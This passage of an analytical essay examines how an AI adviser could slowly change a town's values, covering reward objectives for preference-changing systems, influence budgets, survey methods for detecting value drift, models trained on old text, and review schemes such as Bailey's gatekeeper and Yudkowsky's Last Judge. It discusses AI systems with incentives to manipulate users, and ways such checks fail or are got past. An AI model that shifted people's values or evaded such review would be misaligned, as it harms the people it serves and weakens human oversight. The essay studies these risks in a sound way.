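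| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Influence him | Ignores what he wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in the starting values |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at each step without the AI | Do nothing | Gives up on improving his values beyond that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the AI may not alter how his values develop | Do nothing | Forbids good influence too |
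| Myopic reward | Bob's at the present step only | Do nothing | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | The designer has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Do nothing | May allow nothing except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks most closely match the real-time reward objective, and that chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers most closely match final reward. They also prove that in simple cases, with two cognitive states and no way back, a system that maximizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change the person if doing so raises the average score in the long run. An adviser whose makers scored it on thirty years of customer satisfaction could have that incentive.

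A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, clickbait pleases a user now and disappoints them later, so a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait that a system with a longer horizon might avoid.

Scoring by initial values gives the system no credit for pleasing the person it has created, but it can entrench corruption that was there from the start. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts work. Under his initial values, every showing scores +100, so the best policy is to keep going indefinitely. If Bob recovers by chance, the system will influence him back into being a conspiracy theorist. Asking him again later may not help, since by then he will probably say he wants to stay as he is.

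*Lock-in* is a state in which values can no longer change, or can change only within a narrow range. A *snapshot* is a record, model or preserved mind that fixes the values held at one date. If the company had fixed the adviser to a snapshot from the first year, the adviser would have defended a privacy rating of 80, but with a snapshot from the thirtieth year, it would have defended 40 just as firmly. To choose a safe date, someone has to know when the corruption began.

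Natural shifts reward would do better for the Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist. A system optimizing it would show him one more conspiracy theory, because he wants it at the first step, and then stop, because without the system he would have recovered by the second step. To use this reward, a designer has to know how Bob would have changed without the system. The reward also gives no credit for good changes that only the system could bring about, unless the values he would have had anyway favour them.

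Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from their initial values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each further step of that life at −10, but the assistant would keep encouraging him.

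ParetoUD, one of the objectives Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that no other policy beats on one reward function without doing worse on another. This would allow help that both the old and the new Bob welcome. In the conspiracy example, the two Bobs agree on nothing the system could do, so it does nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the test would probably lead to inaction in many real cases.

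### The same numbers with a different story

The judgment that the conspiracy theorist's values shouldn't count comes from the story rather than the mathematics. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Suppose a man at first resents such conversations and scores them at −100, then comes to value them at +100, but slips back if they stop. His scores are the same as Bob's, but many people would want the system to continue in his case.

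Carroll and colleagues make this point with their own alternative story, and conclude that the formal structure alone may sometimes not be enough to identify the right objective. In the town's case, even a complete record of how residents at every date would rate every way of life might not settle whether they had been corrupted.

The house robot lacked evidence about the true reward. In Bob's case, Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows all of Bob's reward functions and how he moves between them, but the designer still doesn't know which one to serve. Better measurement could help the robot, but the designer needs a standard for choosing among Bob's reward functions. The town may need both better measurement and such a standard.

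*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers the same choice for moral preferences collected at different times. A designer could use the latest preferences, earlier ones or a combination. The paper suggests that later answers may deserve more weight if they reflect well-formed preferences, and less if people gave them without considering all the information in front of them. To apply this test, the designer needs to know how people reached their answers.

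### A budget for influence

A designer who can't say which changes are good might still limit how much an AI system changes people. Kanwal and Tran propose this as one of several constraints. They compare the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system's policy with those expected under a baseline policy. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the system must satisfy

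Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B,

where δ is the per-step limit, B is the total budget and T is the last step.

Suppose the town's privacy rating would have stayed at 80 without the adviser, but fell steadily to 40 over thirty years with it. The distance between the two ratings grows by one and a third points a year, and the yearly distances add up to 620. If δ were 10, the distance would first exceed it in the eighth year, at about 10.7.

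Kanwal and Tran's formula uses δ to limit the distance from the baseline at each step, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. Limiting distance helps catch slow drift. A *rolling baseline*, which compares each year only with the year before, would never have caught the adviser with a limit of 10 points. A *fixed baseline*, which compares each year with the first, gives the same result as Kanwal and Tran's formula in this example, because the rating would otherwise have stayed where it was.

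Because the formula compares expected preferences, it would register no influence from a system that was equally likely to push someone up or down 20 points. It also depends on what the town would have been like without the adviser, which nobody can observe directly. Estimating that would probably require people who had never used the adviser.

A budget also limits good changes as much as bad ones. It would restrain an adviser that persuaded slaveholders to give up slavery as much as one that persuaded the town to give up privacy. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough when people's existing course involves discrimination, addiction or violence.

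The other constraints would rule out some of what the budget allows. One forbids the system to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences, so it couldn't hide burglaries from the residents. This constraint wouldn't stop an adviser that told the truth and changed what people cared about. Another requires that people still support what happened, judging by their preferences at the end of the period. Residents who shared the same corruption would easily meet this requirement.

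### A population of assistants

Tomašev and colleagues model a whole population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V and updates it gradually. The user's values change at random, move towards those of neighbours and respond to feedback from society. That feedback pulls them towards E, the values that would work best under current social conditions. The assistant pulls them back towards M, which reflects what the user valued in the past. Without the neighbours and the random changes, the equations are

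V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t)),

where α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is the strength of the feedback and λ is the speed at which the assistant updates its estimate.

If E moves by v points a year, these equations imply that the user eventually trails it by v(1 + α/λ)/w points. With v = 1 and w = 0.1, the user trails by 10 points without an assistant and by 30 with one for which α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1. In their full analysis, Tomašev and colleagues find that a fixed strength of influence can lock in outdated values, and that more adaptive assistants may reduce this risk.

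The user may not notice. In the model, people use an assistant more when its estimate M is close to their own values V, however far both are from E. In the example, the user's reliance depends only on the 10-point distance between the assistant's estimate and the user's values, not on the 30-point distance from E. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. Heavy use of the town's adviser would therefore show that it agrees with the residents, but not that either is right.

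Distance from E doesn't measure corruption either. Tomašev and colleagues make no moral claim for E, and they note that resisting some social processes can be morally necessary. If conditions in the town reward people for caring less about privacy, the residents furthest from E may be the ones whose values have changed least.

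## What records of earlier judgments can show

Thirty years with the adviser have changed the people who answered the town's first-year survey, but their answers are still on file, so nobody has to rely on a resident's memory to learn that the average was 80. It is harder to find out what people meant by 80 and what it means that they now say 40.

When survey researchers or doctors ask people to rate something twice, the second rating may differ because the thing has changed or because the person now rates it by a different standard. A change in the person's standard is a *yardstick change*. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats an example from the US National Research Council. Someone rates a chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then has a kidney stone, which hurts much more. Afterwards they rate the chronic pain at 5 because their idea of a 7 has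 changed, even though the pain is no better.

### Alpha, beta and gamma change

In 1976 the organisational change researchers Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three reasons why people's ratings of something might change. In *alpha change*, the thing itself has changed and people rate it on the same scale as before. In *beta change*, people have stretched or squeezed the scale, as the kidney-stone patient did. In *gamma change*, they have come to understand the thing differently.

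Suppose the town's survey also asks residents how much privacy they have at home, and the average answer rises from 50 to 70 over the thirty years. The rise would be alpha change if builders had thickened the walls. It would be beta change if residents had become so used to having little privacy that a small amount now seemed like a lot. It would be gamma change if "privacy" used to mean that nobody was listening and now means that the adviser doesn't repeat what it hears.

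*The measurement and control beta change* advises researchers to rule out gamma and beta change before concluding that anything has really changed. It also points out that earlier methods looked for these changes in whole groups, whereas correcting for them requires each person's answers. A town that kept only its average answers couldn't tell whether everyone had changed a little or a few people had changed a lot.

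Medical researchers use the term *response shift* for changes of this kind. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* gives the working definition that Sprangers and Schwartz proposed in 1999, under which the meaning of a person's self-rating can change in three ways:

- *recalibration*, a change in the person's internal standards of measurement;
- *reprioritization*, a change in how much each part of the thing counts;
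- *reconceptualization*, a change in what the person takes the thing to be.

All three make it harder for a doctor to tell whether a treatment worked. But a patient who now gives more weight to friendship and less to physical strength when rating her quality of life may have changed what she cares about for its own sake. The visitor to the town may be looking for that kind of change.

### The then-test

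According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard and colleagues coined the term "response shift" in 1979 to explain a result from a training course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than they had before it, yet said in interviews that it had done them good. Howard and colleagues suspected that the course had changed the participants' standard for dogmatism.

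Their remedy was the *then-test*. People rate themselves before the course and again after it. Immediately after the second rating, they also rate how they now think they were before the course. The researcher treats the difference between the two later ratings as the real change, because people presumably made both by the same standard. The difference between the first rating and the retrospective one is the response shift.

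*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* describes a patient called Bill who rates his pain at 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he decides the 8 should have been a 6. By the then-test, his pain has fallen by one point instead of three, and the other two points are response shift.

The then-test relies on the changed judge twice, for his memory and for his present standard. This may be reasonable for people who have just taken a course on dogmatism, since they probably understand it better now. In the town, using the test means assuming what the visitor is trying to find out. The older residents, whose scores have fallen from 80 to 60, might say that their first-year concern for privacy was about 65 on today's scale. By the then-test, they would now care only 5 points less, and the other 15 points would be response shift. They could be right,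 but people who had learned to remember their old attitude as nervousness would probably say the same. The younger residents can't take the test, because they have no first-year attitude to remember.

### Anchoring vignettes

Another method is to have everyone rate the same fixed examples. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on why this is needed. Kerala has the longest life expectancy of any Indian state and also the highest rate of self-reported illness, while people in Bihar, where medical care is poor and lives are short, report the least illness. Self-reports alone would therefore make Bihar look healthier than Kerala.

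King and colleagues' method, *anchoring vignettes*, has three steps:

1. People rate themselves. In one survey, they said how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from no say to unlimited say.
2. They rate several imaginary people on the same scale, usually five to seven of them, in random order. All the imaginary people in this survey lacked clean drinking water. Alison's candidate was about to win an election on the issue, Jane thought it futile to vote for the opposition, and Moses couldn't vote and suffered in silence.
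3. The researcher replaces each self-rating with its position among that person's own ratings of the vignettes. With Moses, Jane and Alison as the vignettes, the new score is 1 for someone who rates herself below Moses, 2 if she is level with him, 3 if she is between Moses and Jane, and so on up to 7 if she is above Alison. With J vignettes, the scores run from 1 to 2J + 1.

In 2002 researchers put these questions to 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones. Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet in the raw ratings, the Mexicans rated themselves as having less say in government than the Chinese did. Adjusting the ratings with the vignettes reversed the result, as 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses.

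The same method could compare two dates in the town. Suppose the first-year survey included a vignette about a woman whose landlord listens to her telephone calls. Residents in the first year rated her privacy 30 and their own 50. In the thirtieth year, residents rate hers 85 and their own 70. They used to think they had more privacy than she did and now think they have less, so their privacy has fallen even though their rating of it rose from 50 to 70.

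This conclusion depends on two assumptions that King and colleagues set out. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives the situation in each vignette the same way, apart from random error. Thirty years with the adviser could undermine the second assumption. If younger residents think of a listening landlord as a safety service, they are not rating the same situation that the first-year residents rated. King and colleagues accept that no procedure can make answers comparable once a concept's meaning has changed completely.

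### Scoring the old cases again

Both methods try to remove yardstick change so that researchers can see changes in the thing being judged. To find out whether the town's values have changed, the visitor can do the reverse and hold the thing being judged fixed. Suppose residents in the first-year survey also read descriptions of fifty intrusions, such as reading a neighbour's letters, and scored how serious a wrong each one was, with an average of 80. The visitor gives present residents the same fifty descriptions without the old scores, and their average is 40. The drop must come from a change in the people scoring, because the descriptions are the same.

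The residents might only have changed how they use the numbers. To check this, the visitor can also ask them to score other wrongs from the same survey. Suppose stealing a bicycle scored 60 in the first year. If it now scores 30, residents may just be giving everything lower numbers. If it still scores 60, they used to think reading someone's letters was worse than stealing a bicycle and now think the opposite, which a general change in scoring can't explain.

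The visitor would then know that the standard had changed, but not whether the change was for the worse. In 1936 pollsters asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. If Americans today judged the same case more leniently, their standard would also have changed, and many people would call that progress.

The visitor would need to know why people gave the 80 before calling the fall a loss, even by the town's earlier values. People who feared blackmail might accept a 40 once the blackmailers were gone, but those who thought that people shouldn't have to explain themselves to their neighbours probably wouldn't. An archive is therefore much more useful if it records people's reasons as well as their scores.

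### Yardsticks that move by themselves

A standard can also shift without anyone arguing for or against it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, shown one at a time, was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, this share then fell in steps to 6 per cent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students whose share stayed at half judged the last dots as they had judged the first.

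Levari and colleagues then tried to prevent the shift. They told a new group that blue dots would become less common, but the shift still appeared. They asked other students to give the same answer whenever they saw the same dot again, and offered some of them a chance at a $10 bonus for consistency. The shift persisted with and without the bonus, though the money may have reduced it. In the statistical model, the coefficient for the shift was about 22 for students who got no such instruction, 28 for those only asked to be consistent and 15 for those who could also earn the bonus. Knowing about a yardstick change and wanting to resist it were evidently not enough to prevent it.

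The effect extended to moral judgments. In the last of the seven studies, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments. For some of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, and they began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier approved. Levari and colleagues could detect this because they had a comparison group whose mix of proposals never changed, and because about 360 other people had rated the proposals beforehand, which provided a small record of earlier judgments.

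In the town, intrusions presumably became more common, because the adviser listens in every room. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, students stopped calling some borderline dots blue. If people judge intrusions the same way, part of the fall from 80 to 40 could have happened even if the adviser had never mentioned privacy.

Relying on this as a general law would be risky. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that most earlier work, mainly on visual search, found the opposite. When targets were rare, people were less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, and they missed more targets. None of these experiments lasted thirty years, and the direction of the effect seems to depend on the task.

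### Survey archives and memory

People may misremember the past even when nobody has tried to mislead them. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by the psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert that people consistently think their contemporaries are less kind, honest and good than people used to be. Yet in repeated surveys, people at different dates gave the morality of their own time fairly similar ratings, so someone who relied on memory would infer a decline that the survey records don't show.

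The archives could also mislead. If people had become less honest and had also lowered their standard of honesty, the ratings could have stayed level. Records of behaviour are less exposed to this problem, because a researcher can count acts of cooperation, for example, without asking anyone to rate them. Yakura and colleagues also cite a review of experiments suggesting that cooperation between strangers in the United States has increased. The town could count how many people close their curtains or lock their desks, although it would still have to interpret the result.

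### Models trained on old text

A survey archive contains answers only to the questions that somebody thought to ask. First-year residents never said what they thought of an adviser that remembers thirty years of conversation, because no such adviser existed. Researchers have begun to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text from a single period, so that the models can respond to new questions. Such a model reflects what people wrote in that period, though not any particular person's mind.

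An early project, *ProgressGym* (2024), trained modern models further on text from each of nine centuries, but the modern text they had already learned from could still affect their answers. Several teams have since trained models on old text from the start. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, a model trained only on text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which was trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models by economic historians with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946.

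Some of these models clearly reproduce past values. Yakura and colleagues took 12 moral questions from old Gallup polls and the US General Social Survey, turned each into an unfinished sentence, and had talkie complete it many times. They discarded incoherent or empty completions and favored the position that appeared most often. The completions justified the death penalty for murder and spanking a child who misbehaves. They also described interracial marriage as unsuccessful, on the grounds that racial differences prevent harmony.

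*TimeCapsule* (2026) tests word associations rather than verdicts. It maps fifty terms about civilisation and empire by how closely a model associates them. In a model of nineteenth-century writing, "progress" falls near "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while in a modern model it falls near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". This suggests how writers used the word, but not whether they approved of conquest.

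The prompt can also determine how much prejudice appears. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) prompted two models trained on pre-1918 Polish text with a period phrase meaning "the Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, and the larger one invented population figures that contradicted each other within three lines. Given a neutral opening for a news item from Warsaw, the larger model produced a birth notice. The stereotype shows that the smaller model had learned the prejudice, but not how often people at the time expressed it, because the prompt had already named the subject.

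### Testing the snapshots

A model of the past is useful as outside evidence only if later values haven't leaked into it. Luo and colleagues tested for later knowledge by measuring how probable descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 were under each model. As expected, the descriptions were less probable under the historical models when the events came after their cutoff dates, while the probabilities under a modern model stayed fairly level. Some leaks remain, though. Talkie correctly named the American president of 1936, although its text was supposed to stop at the end of 1930.

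Leaked values are harder to find than leaked facts. After training a model on old text, developers usually train it further to hold a conversation, often using a modern model to write the examples or judge the replies. Luo and colleagues warn that this reintroduces modern habits. They built TypewriterLM's example replies from the words of documents written before the cutoff, but still used modern models to help write and select the questions. If the town trained a first-year model and let the adviser grade its replies, the adviser might gradually train the old view of privacy out of it.

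*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. It used 866 questions, and nearly all the correct answers came from texts of the period. The model talkie did best at assigning high probabilities to what period writers had written, and much worse when it had to compose its own answers. On the tasks that required writing a passage or a line of dialogue in period style, talkie scored 32.9 and a modern model, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7, on a scale where authentic answers would average about 90.

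Underwood and colleagues found that good modern models exaggerate when they imitate the past. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and women become too pious. An adviser that imitated a first-year resident could likewise make her more nervous about privacy than anyone was, which would confirm what the town already believes about her. Modern judges may not catch the mistake. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that modern models fine-tuned on period prose could fool an automated judge, although human readers could still tell their imitations from real period prose.

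Talking to a historical model can still correct people's picture of the past. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in Britain and the United States converse with either talkie or a modern model and predict its moral verdicts. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people a hundred years ago had valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among the others. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group.

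The participants who talked to talkie were not significantly more likely than the others to say they had reconsidered their own values. They also knew it was a historical model, and often asked it about women's rights, race and homosexuality, where they probably expected the past to look worst. They were judging the past by the values of 2026. Residents who talked to a first-year model might similarly learn what people used to think about privacy and become even happier that they no longer think that way.

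A series of models with different cutoff dates might be more useful than a single one. Yakura and colleagues suggest a "century ladder" running from 1900 to 2000. In the town, models with cutoffs five years apart could help the visitor find when the view of privacy began to change, and she could then look at what the adviser was doing at the time. She would still have to decide whether the earlier or the later view was better.

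### What the archive leaves out

Old text comes mostly from people who could write and get published. Underwood and colleagues looked for books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay and Tokyo, but they acknowledge that published writing still overrepresents the experience of elites. A model trained on the books of a slaveholding society would learn much more from the slaveholders than from the people they enslaved, whose judgment would matter most.

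The town's survey probably has a similar gap. The people who cared most about privacy may have refused to answer a survey about it, in which case the true first-year average was above 80. Other people may never have mentioned things they took for granted, such as talking at dinner without being recorded. The survey would then contain no sign of the loss, and a model trained on the town's letters might not either.

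The words in an archive can also change meaning. Levari and colleagues note that a 1960 Webster's dictionary defined "aggression" as an unprovoked attack or invasion, and that some people now apply the word to asking someone where they are from. They take no position on whether the wider meaning is better. A reader today who didn't know about the change could badly misread a complaint about aggression from 1960. In the town, "alone at home" may once have meant that nobody could hear, and may now mean only that nobody else is in the room. If so, a resident scoring an archived case about a woman alone at home would picture a different situation from the one recorded.

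Other writing from the same date can help recover an old meaning, but present readers have to find it and interpret it. They also choose which cases to rescore and which old reasons to take seriously. Unless someone from the first year has been kept unchanged to explain the 80, the town has to rely on readers the adviser has already influenced. Thirty years of files is a lot to read, so many residents would probably ask the adviser for a summary.

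## An earlier self kept as judge

A preserved resident from the first year could explain what she had meant by 80, and could answer questions the survey never asked. In 1998 Doug Bailey proposed something similar for individuals on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how people might one day live far longer and redesign their own minds. Bailey wanted a safeguard for people who experiment on themselves. His protocol works like this:

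1. An AI "gatekeeper" keeps one backup of the person's mind.
2. The person spends 24 hours changing her mind in any way she likes.
3. The gatekeeper wakes the backup and lets it examine the current self.
4. If the backup finds the current self acceptable, the gatekeeper saves the current self as the new backup. If the backup finds it suicidal, psychotic or just "weird", the gatekeeper overwrites the current self with the backup.
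5. The next day begins.

The judge knows the person better than any friend could, and hasn't been through the last 24 hours. Another member, Scott Badger, asked why a new self who was pleased with her development wouldn't make a secret copy before the gatekeeper could erase her. Bailey (1998), in *Re: Mind Survival Strategies*, answered that the new self would have only provisional rights, which wouldn't include setting up a gatekeeper of her own.

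### Getting past the judge

Bailey himself found a loophole in the protocol. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to remove her capacity for guilt, but waits because she expects her backup to refuse. The backup sees nothing wrong on Monday night, so the gatekeeper saves her, plan included, as the new backup. When she removes the guilt on Tuesday, her judge is the self who planned it, and approves. Letting the backup read her intentions might help, but Bailey thought the protocol would still fail if she came up with the plan only after Monday's approval. That seems too pessimistic, because Tuesday's judge would then have no such plan and might still refuse the change.

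Another member, Hal Finney, described a failure that requires no deceit, in a message that Hanson (1998) quotes in the same thread. Someone might be drawn into a cult so gradually that no single day's change looks alarming. The gatekeeper updates the judge each night, so the judge is never more than a day behind. Once she fully belongs to the cult, so does the judge, who will resist any attempt to get her out. Finney also imagined someone drifting into a rigid, joyless outlook that only a mind-blowing experience could break, and the judge would reject that experience.

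Finney still saw some use in the daily check. In a later message (Finney 1998), he compared the changes it would prevent to religious conversions and extremely powerful drug experiences. These may be good for the person, but the self of the day before would often refuse them. He described the protocol as a way to commit to "a policy of gradual change", which limits the speed of change but not its total extent.

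### Rolling and fixed baselines

Bailey's daily judge is a rolling baseline, since it compares each self only with the one before. To fix the loophole, he proposed adding a fixed baseline, in which the original self, called t0, would also review every later self. If t0 rejected the second later self, the person could go back to the first or start again from t0. A hidden plan might still get through one review, but t0 would see the result at the next.

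Suppose a person's values move one point between reviews, always in the same direction, and an alarm sounds when the judge finds a difference of more than three points. With a rolling baseline, the difference is one point every time, so the alarm never sounds, even after thirty reviews, when her values are thirty points from where they began. With a fixed baseline, the difference grows by one point at each review, so the alarm sounds at the fourth.

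The rolling baseline also makes it harder to come back. If the person realized what had happened and returned to her original values in a day, she would move thirty points at once and set off the alarm. To avoid that, she would have to spread her return over at least ten reviews.

A compromise is to renew the backup less often. If the gatekeeper renews it at every tenth review, the alarm catches any steady change faster than 0.3 points per review, because ten steps of 0.3 add up to three points. Renewing the backup even less often lowers that threshold, but any regular schedule will still miss a steady change that is slow enough.

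A fixed baseline has the opposite fault, because it can set off the alarm when nothing has corrupted the person's values. Suppose their values drift at random, moving one point up or down between reviews with equal probability. They will eventually be more than three points from where they started, on average at the sixteenth review. Someone growing steadily wiser by a point at a time would set off the alarm at the fourth review, and so would someone whose values a cult was changing at the same rate.

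Because t0 is a mind, it could listen to the later self's reasons before deciding. Still, few adults would want to need the approval of their ten-year-old selves. Bailey thought the biggest danger was that t0 wouldn't understand what was good about the later self and would put an absolute limit on the person's development.

### Friends who change together

Hanson, an economist, objected that the protocol treats people as more separate than they are. He argued that a day is too short to find out whether you like a new version of yourself, but after a week or a month that version has made promises and done business with people who won't want to undo it all. Clients and colleagues would put up with only so many meetings that the other person had forgotten. Hanson also imagined two friends, a man and a woman, who change together in a way they both like. When the gatekeepers wake their backups,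 his backup disapproves of the change and hers doesn't. If he reverts, she loses the friend she has now, and he no longer quite knows her.

Hanson concluded that review by an old version is useful but takes too many resources to use often, and that reversing a change gets harder the longer people wait. This is a problem for the fixed baseline, which is most useful against slow changes. In the town, restoring one resident to her first-year self would take away thirty years of her marriage and leave her surrounded by people who still consult the adviser. Restoring everyone is impossible because the younger residents have no first-year selves to restore.

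Most of these problems come from overwriting people. The town could instead wake one preserved resident, ask her what she thinks and leave everybody else as they are. The living could then weigh her verdict as evidence, or ignore it.

### Copies that start afresh

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply the idea to whole institutions. They ask whether AI that can do any task as well as a person could allow an institution to pursue the same values for millions of years. Written records are too incomplete for this. For example, nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies raise, because they didn't write down enough of their views. A stored mind, such as an AI system or a *whole-brain emulation* (a working digital copy of a person's brain), could consider a new case and give an answer.

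When a question is new or the stakes are high, the institution would start a copy of the stored mind in its original state, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for its judgment. This copy hasn't been through the years of work that could have changed its values. Each new case would go to a fresh copy, so the baseline stays fixed.

AI systems that learn as they go would still do most of the institution's work. The institution could reset these systems often, or have less experienced copies supervise them. For example, an AI might spend a long time researching a problem, but copies of it that had thought about the problem much less would have to approve every new insight.

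Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, though they say they have no argument that identifies and excludes every source. They ask whether such stability is possible, and they warn that the same methods would block changes people reach by learning and reflection. They also say that repeatedly resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that resetting AI systems might too.

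No one has emulated a human brain, so the town can't preserve a resident, and no one has run Bailey's protocol. But a company can already store an AI model and run it again years later, so the town could keep the adviser's first-year version. That version would not have been through thirty years of adjustment to the residents' changing answers. However, it would reflect how the company trained it in the first year, which may be quite different from what the residents valued.

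### The Last Judge

A judge with earlier values could also examine a change before it happens. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI system should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, then act where those wishes agreed. Since the design might contain a mistake, he considered letting someone see the predicted outcome before the system became impossible to stop. This *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would answer with a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop.

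Yudkowsky was uneasy about this and asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. The abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. Yudkowsky thinks even the best future is certain to contain something that would horrify people today. If so, a judge's horror is only weak evidence that a future is bad.

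Limiting the judge to one bit, a yes or a no, keeps her from redesigning the future to suit herself. Yudkowsky's rule allows off switches but not steering wheels. If the judge says no, the programmers might try another design, but he thought they should rethink their whole strategy first. He would allow them about three attempts, which would give them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future, and he considered a team incompetent if it needed more.

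Even a yes-or-no decision can be hard. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the system follows each infant's own wishes so literally that infants never grow into anything their parents would recognise as human. The Last Judge would see the grieving parents, read the philosophers' sophisticated justifications and have to decide whether to shut the system down. Yudkowsky expected that if he wrote ten such questions, he wouldn't get all ten right.

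Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page that Yudkowsky edited, illustrates the choice with ancient Greeks who have built such a system. If they look at the outcome, they may be so horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in combat that they stop the system. If they refuse on principle to look, an unnoticed fault may turn their world into paperclips. To reduce the temptation to meddle, the page suggests shutting a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that nobody outside learns anything beyond the answer.

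The Greeks could tell their judge to answer 0 only for something as bad as the paperclips. She would then stop the disasters that nearly everyone would recognise, without demanding deaths in combat. But this judge would probably allow the town's fall from 80 to 40, since the town is full of contented people.

The page also considers giving the vote to a predicted, better-informed version of the people who built the system, which might avoid some of the Greeks' narrowness. Thomas Cederborg objects in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that the prediction may contain the same mistake as the plan it is supposed to check. In his example, the designers want a wiser version of a man called Steve, but because they misunderstand what a human mind is, their procedure produces a mind based on Steve's neurons that isn't Steve. This mind knows it didn't come from a human and sees that the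 plan is bad, but it feels so uncomfortable about vetoing something humans began that it approves. The real Steve can't help, because he doesn't understand what is wrong with the plan or the procedure.

Cederborg also describes two failures of a more ordinary kind. If the judge keeps answering 0, the designers may decide it is broken and disable it, especially if they fear a rival is about to launch something worse. And a judge that works fairly well could make designers careless, much as a seat belt would endanger a driver who thought it made crashes harmless.

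### How much to tell the judge

Suppose the townspeople could preserve a resident in the first year and wake her in the thirtieth. If they tell her only that a machine listens in every room, she will probably be appalled, but she might be equally appalled by a good change she didn't understand. To understand this one, she may have to live in the town for a year, make friends there and use the adviser. By then she may approve for the same reasons as everyone else.

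The visitor from the earlier example, who began with a probability of corruption of 0.2, could work out what the preserved resident's verdict is worth at each stage. The rates in this table are invented:

| What the judge has had | Disapproves if corrupt | Disapproves if improved | Probability of corruption if she disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour's briefing | 90% | 80% | 0.22 |
| A week of questions | 70% | 30% | 0.37 |
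| A year in the town | 5% | 5% | 0.20 |

Only her answer after the week of questions tells the visitor much, because she nearly always says no after an hour and yes after a year. It is unclear whether any amount of briefing would produce rates like those in the middle row, and the answer probably varies with the change. Yudkowsky distinguishes wishes that a person would accept as soon as someone explained them, wishes that would take long education and argument, and wishes that the person would find incomprehensible. A week's briefing might be enough for the easier cases. No briefing would be enough for an incomprehensible wish, though Yudkowsky could imagine trusting such a wish if there were a comprehensible reason to.

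Finnveden and colleagues accept that even a freshly started copy may drift as it learns what it needs to know for the case. They suggest looking for three signs of drift. The more-informed copy may want something that plainly contradicts what the original said. A short, accurate summary of its wishes may convince a less-informed copy that the more-informed one has broken a rule they never wanted broken. Or the verdict may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments, which the institution could test by informing several copies in different ways.

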